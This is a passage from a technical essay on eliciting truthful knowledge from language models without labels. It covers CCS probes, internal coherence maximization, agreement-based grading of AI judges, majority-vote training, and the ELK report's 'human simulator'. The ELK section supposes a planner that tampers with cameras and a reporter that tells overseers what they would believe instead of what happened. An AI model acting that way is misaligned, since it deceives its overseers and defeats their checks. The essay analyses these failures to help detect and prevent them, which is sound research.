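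In another experiment, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, and the probes still performed well on other topics.

The planted features did not always mislead the probes. On a task about the topics of encyclopedia entries, two other unsupervised methods still found the right answer in Chinchilla's activations when the text ended in "Banana" or "Shed". A model trained to follow instructions was also less sensitive to planted features, and Alice's opinion had to appear about five times before it had a clear effect. These results suggest that the probes find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that this feature is sometimes truth.

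The consistency loss itself seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This method doesn't use the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the two methods' predictions agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

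Later versions of CCS improve the search for a truth direction but still don't determine which end of it means true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces training with a linear problem that can be solved directly, and finds that truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) share a small set of directions. The solutions are eigenvectors, so reversing the sign of one gives another solution. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on the original two loss terms, so true and false can still be swapped when the scores for a statement and its negation sum to one.

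### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model's own predictions instead of a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximization or ICM, looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Each example contains a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and the label is the word "True" or "False". The score of a labelled set D is

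$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where P is the model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, I(D) is the number of logical conflicts, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The model sees the other labelled examples in its prompt. If the labels follow a concept it can recognise, each label is easy to predict from the rest.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one gradually:

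1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight, and resolves any logical conflicts.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds more probable.
3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, it compares the consistent options for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the new set of labels if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and decreases during the search.

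The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 and can correct earlier labels. Developers then put the labelled examples in a prompt or train the model on them.

Under the simple logical rules, two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. Without such rules, the algorithm can collapse by giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues found that this almost always happened when the task was to compare two responses, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) helps explain why the collapse scores well. When all the examples in a prompt had the same label, models with up to 8 billion parameters tended to repeat it, and their accuracy fell to 12% or less. Uniform labels are therefore very predictable, although they give no information about the claims.

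The table compares the accuracy of CCS probes, models trained on ICM labels, and models trained on labels from people or the benchmark. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two directions, while ICM outputs the words "True" and "False" and doesn't require choosing a layer or direction.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
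| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People managed only about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability in which the model already exceeded them.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Anthropic's first version of the study used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

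Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. They created pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked which poem was better but did not mention the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would have been consistent and easy to predict from one another, but so would labels based on many other features, and nothing led the search to this one. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning that the model readily connects them with the task.

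### What the words "True" and "False" contribute

ICM usually gets true and false the right way round without being given any labels, so at least one premise of the symmetry argument must be wrong. On some tasks, the first premise is wrong because the rule does not stay the same when true and false are swapped. Suppose a maths problem has three different proposed answers, one of which is right. The correct labels are True, False and False. Swapping them gives False, True and True, which breaks the logical rule that two different answers can't both be right.

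Comparisons of two responses have no such protection. For each pair, "A is better" and "B is better" must get opposite labels, and exchanging the labels preserves this. The direction can then come only from the other term, which measures how well the model predicts the labels. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
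- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The labels False, True, False, True satisfy the logical rule, and so do True, False, True, False. The model scores the first set higher because it learned from ordinary text what "harmless" and "True" mean. The third premise fails because the model treats the names "True" and "False" differently, so swapping them changes the score. This is the same remedy as taking concept names from a pretrained image model.

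An experiment by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* strongly supports this explanation, although they designed it for another purpose. They put a few examples in the prompt and labelled half of them True and half False at random. Swapping the two words in a random set of labels gives an equally probable set, so the examples carry no information about direction. Yet four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the maths problems and 13 on the misconceptions, compared with no examples. On the comparisons of responses, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of its accuracy with correct labels. The examples showed the model the format of the task, and its existing knowledge of the two words must have supplied the direction. On the blog posts, however, random labels made the model less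 accurate than it was without examples.

Experiments with reversed labels show how strongly a model favours the usual meanings of the label words. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, classified 92.5% of short film reviews correctly after eight correctly labelled examples. After eight examples with "positive" and "negative" reversed, it followed the reversed labels on 52.6% of reviews and the usual meanings on the rest. A model that had fully switched to the reversed labels would have followed them on more than 90%. The reversed labels were therefore much harder for this model to predict, and ICM would give them a lower score.

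Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and treats it as evidence that the models cannot learn reversed meanings. But this rate counts predictions that match both the correct label and its reversed version, which is impossible, so any model would score zero, even one that followed the reversed labels perfectly.

The protection that word meanings provide gets weaker as the prompt gets longer. On film reviews, one reversed example lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted reversed labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which applies language models to illicit promotions online, found that reversed and meaningless label words could perform as well as the original ones once the model learned from the examples. In another setting in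 the same paper, meaningless words performed worse than the original ones however many examples the prompt contained. ICM prompts are long, with up to 160 examples when the task is to compare responses.

With enough examples, reversed labels can outweigh a learner's strong initial belief that "True" has its usual meaning. Suppose an ideal learner starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning over the reverse. Whichever meaning applies, it predicts each label correctly 90% of the time. It then sees ten examples with reversed labels, of which nine match what it would predict under the reversed meaning and one does not. Each match favours the reversed meaning by a factor of 9 and the mismatch counts against it by the same factor, so together the ten examples favour it by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. The learner's odds are now about 43,000 to 1 in favour of the reversed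 meaning, and it predicts further reversed labels as well as a learner shown correct labels would predict correct ones.

ICM scores each label given all the others, so for such a learner the correct labels and the reversed ones would again score almost equally in a large data set. The start of the search would still favour the correct labels, because there are only a few labelled examples at that point and the words largely keep their ordinary meanings. Real language models differ from this ideal learner, as the Llama results show, but the calculation suggests that a model that learns better from its prompt may provide less protection against the reversed labels.

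Wen and colleagues tested the search on TruthfulQA with all its initial labels wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the algorithm later corrected the early labels. A more direct test would replace "True" and "False" with two meaningless words on a task whose logical rule is symmetric. If the meanings of the words normally determine which label goes with which answer, about half of the runs in this test should end with the labels swapped.

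### Replications and simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, even with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, and other researchers told them of similar problems. On the comparisons of responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. A developer without labels would not know when to stop the algorithm.

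They also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The original method treated predicted labels as consistent only if two answers to the same question got the same predicted label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, four wrong answers to a question about European cities must be labelled all True or all False. This leaves two possible labellings instead of 16, and if one answer is obviously wrong, the other three must be wrong too. The rule does not reveal which labelling is correct, since swapping True and False still satisfies it, but it makes the task much easier.

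Shrivastava and colleagues found that a simpler method did nearly as well as ICM. It uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next and corrects logical conflicts between rounds. It closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones when used to prompt a model, and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap when used for training. But when the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers suggest that training on many correct labels teaches the model something new, which training on its own labels cannot do.

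Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the strongest theoretical defence of these methods in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which one can compute by predicting each answer in turn, given the earlier ones. They prove that favouring coherent answers amounts to favouring those that are easy to compress under the model's existing expectations. Among methods of this kind, the one whose expectations are closest to the process that generated the data has the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest practical choice.

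Consistent with the symmetry argument, Qiu and colleagues write that the supervision is already present in the pretrained model. If that model assigned the correct and exchanged answers equal probability, their coherence would be equal too. Using joint probability also keeps the preference for the correct labels from fading as it did in the calculation above. The unusual convention lowers the ideal learner's probability only once, at the start, so the reversed labels remain 999 times less probable however many examples there are. ICM predicts every label from all the others, which Qiu and colleagues describe as a two-way variant of their objective. Their main theorem assumes that some correct labels are available, and their account of when coherence succeeds with no labels remains a conjecture.

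### When another concept is more salient

Pretrained word meanings can determine which group of statements is true, but they may not lead a method to group statements by truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using probes and repeated prompting, a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. For the unsupervised probes, they again used labels to choose the better direction, so swapping "true" and "false" cannot explain the failures.

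They first added irrelevant features to solutions of maths problems. When the text said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The size of the effect seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

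The second test used statements by politicians and other public figures, each labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method produced answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only certain combinations of many probes avoided this. Naming the intended concept in plain English in the prompt therefore did not ensure that a method used that concept.

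An uneven mix of true and false claims can also hurt CCS. CCS subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between true and false along with the difference between the final words. As expected, CCS did worse on maths solutions when all the training claims were correct. When all of them were incorrect, it did at least as well as on a balanced set, which this reasoning does not explain.

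The problem also appeared in detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

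The methods also did not show when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, their predictions were about equally confident on both.

To separate truth from a rival feature, developers need labels for statements on which the two differ. Alice's random opinions differ from the truth half the time, so five labelled examples would expose them with 97% probability. A feature that agrees with the truth on 95% of statements would take an average of 20 randomly chosen labels to expose. If the feature represents what people generally believe, it differs from the truth on exactly the statements that people get wrong, so people's labels for those statements would favour the belief over the truth.

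## Judging stronger systems by agreement

Developers can test a probe or a set of self-made labels on film reviews and school maths, because people know the answers, but not on questions that nobody can check. For those, they can instead have several judges, human or artificial, mark the same answers, and study how often the judges agree. If the judges err independently, their votes alone show how far each one is from guessing. But the votes cannot show whether the judges are good or exactly backwards, or expose a mistake that all the judges share.

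### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges mark each answer as right or wrong, and 60% of the answers are right. The judges are correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, and their mistakes are independent. All three accept an answer if it is right and none of them errs (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.3024) or if it is wrong and they all err (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0024). All three therefore accept 30.48% of answers.

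Suppose instead that only 40% of the answers are right and the judges are terrible, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. All three judges accept a right answer in 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0024 of cases and a wrong one in 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.3024. The total is again 30.48%. The table gives all eight voting patterns for the good judges. For the terrible judges, the two middle columns swap and the totals stay the same.

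| Votes of judges 1, 2 and 3 | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 30.24% | 0.24% | 30.48% |
| yes, yes, no | 12.96% | 0.56% | 13.52% |
| yes, no, yes | 7.56% | 0.96% | 8.52% |
| no, yes, yes | 3.36% | 2.16% | 5.52% |
| yes, no, no | 3.24% | 2.24% | 5.48% |
| no, yes, no | 1.44% | 5.04% | 6.48% |
| no, no, yes | 0.84% | 8.64% | 9.48% |
| no, no, no | 0.36% | 20.16% | 20.52% |

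Someone who sees only the totals can still infer a lot. Let π be the share of right answers and aᵢ the accuracy of judge i. Let eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is zero for a judge who guesses at random and negative for one who does worse.

1. Judges 1 and 2 accept 58% and 56% of the answers, and both accept 44%. Unrelated judges with those rates would both accept only 32.48%. The excess, 0.1152, equals π(1 − π)e₁e₂.
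2. The excess is 0.0768 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.0576 for judges 2 and 3. Therefore 0.1152 × 0.0768 / 0.0576 = 0.1536 equals π(1 − π)e₁².
3. Judge 1's acceptance rate is ½ + ½(2π − 1)e₁. Since it is 0.58, (2π − 1)e₁ = 0.16.
4. Because 4π(1 − π) = 1 − (2π − 1)², it follows that e₁² = 4 × 0.1536 + 0.16² = 0.64.

So e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, judge 1 is right 90% of the time and 60% of the answers are right; if it is −0.8, those figures are 10% and 40%. Each excess contains a product of two judges' values, so reversing the sign of all three values leaves every excess unchanged. This reversal again exchanges true and false, this time in an answer key that nobody has.

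The model behind this calculation comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true response is unavailable. Their key assumption is that the observers' responses are independent once the true response is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. The model later became a standard tool for combining the work of paid online annotators.

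Machine learning researchers have since used similar ideas to grade classifiers. Platanios and colleagues estimated error rates from how often classifiers agree on unlabelled data, and *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) added logical constraints between categories. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), Corrada-Emmanuel stopped assuming that a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Three judges then have six accuracies, and the share of right answers is a seventh unknown. The judges can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent equations. Corrada-Emmanuel proved that for independent judges these equations have exactly two solutions, one of which is correct.

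### Judges who beat chance

Researchers usually choose between the two solutions by assuming that judges do better than guessing. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three versions of this assumption: every judge's accuracy is at least 50%, their average accuracy is, or one particular judge's is. One trusted judge is enough because the false solution reverses the estimated accuracy of every judge at once. Knowing how common each category is also works, as it does for concepts. Corrada-Emmanuel's example is American tax records, where high earners are known to be the minority.

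The assumption is fairly safe for familiar questions but less so for questions where intuition misleads, because judges who learned from the same popular writing could be wrong more often than right.

Shared errors are a more serious problem because they can make the estimates wrong even when every judge beats chance. Suppose the three judges rely on one textbook. According to the textbook, 60% of the answers are right, and the judges agree with it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, departing from it independently of one another. Their votes then match the table exactly, and the calculation gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but these are only rates of agreement with the textbook. If the textbook is correct 75% of the time, both for answers it marks right and for those it marks wrong, judge 1 is correct in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases, and the others in 65% and 60%.

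Some shared errors can be detected. Corrada-Emmanuel's formula can return impossible values, such as an accuracy above 100% or a complex number, and these prove that the judges were not independent. In the case of the textbook, the formula returns sensible values because the judges are independent given what the textbook says. In Corrada-Emmanuel's experiments, even small correlations remained hard to handle.

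Language models that grade other models' answers make systematic errors, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two such judges, both already in commercial use, that gave highly repeatable verdicts (reliability above 0.95) but had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers influenced the verdict. Asking such a judge again with the answers in the same order mostly repeats the bias, and a second judge with the same bias would repeat it too.

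### What disagreement proves

We can conclude more from disagreement between judges than from agreement. If two judges disagree on 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so they make at least 30 errors between them and cannot both be more than 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. A user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether there is any answer key under which all the judges would meet it. If there is none, at least one judge is below the minimum, but the alarm does not identify which one.

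The published demonstration contains an error. GPT-4 and a group of researchers had each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as "first better", "second better" or "tie". *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that no answer key makes both graders more than 46% accurate on all three grades. But if GPT-4 was right every time, the key has 4 firsts, 18 seconds and 3 ties. By the published counts, the researchers gave the same grade in 3, 10 and 3 of those cases, which makes them 75%, 56% and 100% accurate. Both graders are then above 46% on every grade, so the alarm should not have gone off. This error doesn't affect the underlying logic or its main limit, which is that no such alarm can go off when all the judges agree on the same wrong answers.

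A single system's answers can also contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied systems whose individual decisions people cannot grade. They searched for inputs on which a system broke rules that any correct set of answers must obey. In chess without pawns or castling, for example, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, usually gave consistent estimates, but in one position changing the board's orientation shifted its estimate of the winning chances by 69 percentage points. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of the two estimates must have been badly wrong, without knowing which.

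The rate of contradictions found depends on how hard one looks. An evolutionary search for positions that maximise inconsistency found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search made failures three to seven times rarer but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues warn that failing to find faults does not show that a system has none.

Some rules also fail to detect particular errors. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules for forecasts. A forecaster that reports 1 − p whenever the true probability is p passes the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. It also passes the rule that P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B), because the reversal subtracts each side from 2. But it fails the rule that an event cannot be more likely than its consequences.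 If a team has a 10% chance of winning a tournament and an 80% chance of surviving the group stage, the reversed forecaster reports 90% and 20%. No rule of this kind can detect errors in a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong but consistent with one another.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some consistency rules and little correlation for others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until the contradictions disappeared. It became more consistent on the rules it had optimised, but not on other rules, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A good understanding of the world makes forecasts consistent, but a forecaster does not gain that understanding by removing contradictions.

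### Training on the majority's answer

Developers also use agreement as a reward, which lets them train a model without knowing the correct answers. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem, and training rewards those that reach the most common final answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single problem. Let p be the model's probability of giving the majority answer, and let k be the weight of a penalty that keeps training close to the current model. The ideal response to the reward is

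$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/k}}{p\,e^{1/k} + 1 - p},$$

which multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor each time. With k = 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, that the model's most likely answer approaches a probability of 1 even if it is wrong.

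He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In larger runs with majority votes, accuracy at first kept pace with training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even under the most stable settings. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), developers can use a small set of correctly labelled problems to tell when to stop training.

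The early gains depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority votes helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward for agreement.

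Models trained on majority votes still improve, even though a vote adds no information about its own problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the effect that training on some problems has on others. Each training step combines the corrections from a whole batch, and a problem's own correction accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The combined update still made the correct answer more likely, to a first approximation, on 82% of 76 problems where the majority was wrong.

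Errors cancel in this way only if they point in different directions. The sum of 400 unrelated errors of equal size is typically about 20 times as large as one error, while 400 errors in the same direction add up to 400 times one. On five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as random ones. They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards. Randomly flipping up to 30% of them only shortened the update and left its direction intact. In theory, flipping 30% shortens it to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its original length. When they flipped the same fraction by a common rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer kept its original direction.

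The cancellation applies to single steps, and training on correct answers still gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many problems share an error, as with widespread misconceptions. This is another form of the textbook problem. In both cases, a low error rate offers no protection if the errors have a common cause.

### Settling a reversal with poor labels

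A few correct labels can settle which group of statements is true, and a vote over labels still works if the supervisor is barely better than a coin. Suppose a system separates the two groups perfectly, and developers collect n labels, each correct with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that the vote picks the wrong naming is at most

$$e^{-2n(a - 1/2)^2},$$

a bound that *Snorkel* (2017) applies to votes by crowd workers. With 150 labels of 60% accuracy, this is e⁻³, or about 5%, and the actual risk is below 1%. If the system separates the two groups only 90% correctly, each label favours the right naming with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the same guarantee takes about 234 labels.

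A reversed system is wrong about every statement, so every label gives evidence about whether a system is reversed. The labels can be poor as long as their errors are independent.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

A rival that is harder to rule out differs from the truth only where the supervisor is mistaken. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes such a rival. In the report's setting, an AI system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted video looks fine.

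Developers want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They would train it on cases that a person has watched and labelled. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the predictor represents. Another, the human simulator, predicts what the video will show and answers as a person who watched it would. According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the terms used for concepts, this is a grounding problem.

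Suppose a person labels 1,000 cases and is fooled in 50 of them. The table shows how many labels each reporter matches.

| Reporter | All 1,000 labels | The 950 correct labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | 950 |
| Direct translator with yes and no exchanged | 50 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 950 |

The labels immediately rule out the exchanged reporter. The human simulator fits them better than the truth does if the mistakes stay in, and equally well if the developers manage to remove the mistakes. Ten times as many labels of the same kind would multiply every number in the table by ten, because the person's systematic errors do not average out.

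Agreement among reporters does not show that their answers are true either. Three reporters that all simulate the same person will agree, and the three-judge calculation will measure their accuracy against that person's beliefs. Consistency checks have the same problem, because someone fooled by a camera into believing that a vault contains a diamond still has consistent beliefs.

One proposed remedy resembles the entropy objectives for concepts. A human simulator often has to answer as an uncertain person would, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one possible world that fits the video, then describe that world. Its answers vary as much as the reward requires but don't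 reveal what happened in the vault. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's internal state, this trick is too, so penalties on complexity or computing time do not exclude it.

### The objection from rich knowledge

One may object that exclusive-or and modular addition are too simple to represent real knowledge, which connects each concept to thousands of others. Few exchanges of concepts preserve all those connections. A system that exchanged "diamond" with "picture of a diamond" would soon make absurd claims about weight, price and hardness. Text embeddings can also be translated between models without paired examples, which shows how much structure alone can determine.

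This is a good argument against wholesale relabellings, which have to be consistent with every rule at once. It does not apply to the human simulator, which uses "diamond" correctly wherever a person can check and departs from the truth only where the person would be fooled. Such a rival can exist without any symmetry because it only has to agree with the truth on everything that developers check. A task with a trivial symmetry group can therefore still allow a second grounding.

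Richer knowledge does help, because it lets people check more. Suppose the developers put a scale under the diamond. A thief who tampers only with the camera no longer fools them, so labels made with both instruments favour the direct translator over a reporter that simulates someone watching the video. The remaining alternative is a reporter that simulates someone who sees both the video and the scale, and it errs only when both are misleading. Each independent instrument leaves fewer cases in which people's beliefs differ from the truth. To eliminate those cases, the developers would need checks that no action available to the planner could defeat.

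The Alignment Research Center works on the worst case, so its counterexamples show that a bad reporter is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. A human simulator has to reproduce how a person draws conclusions from video, which could take more computation than reading a fact that the predictor already represents plainly. The simulator would need less computation if the predictor's concepts were so unlike human ones that translating them was the harder task.
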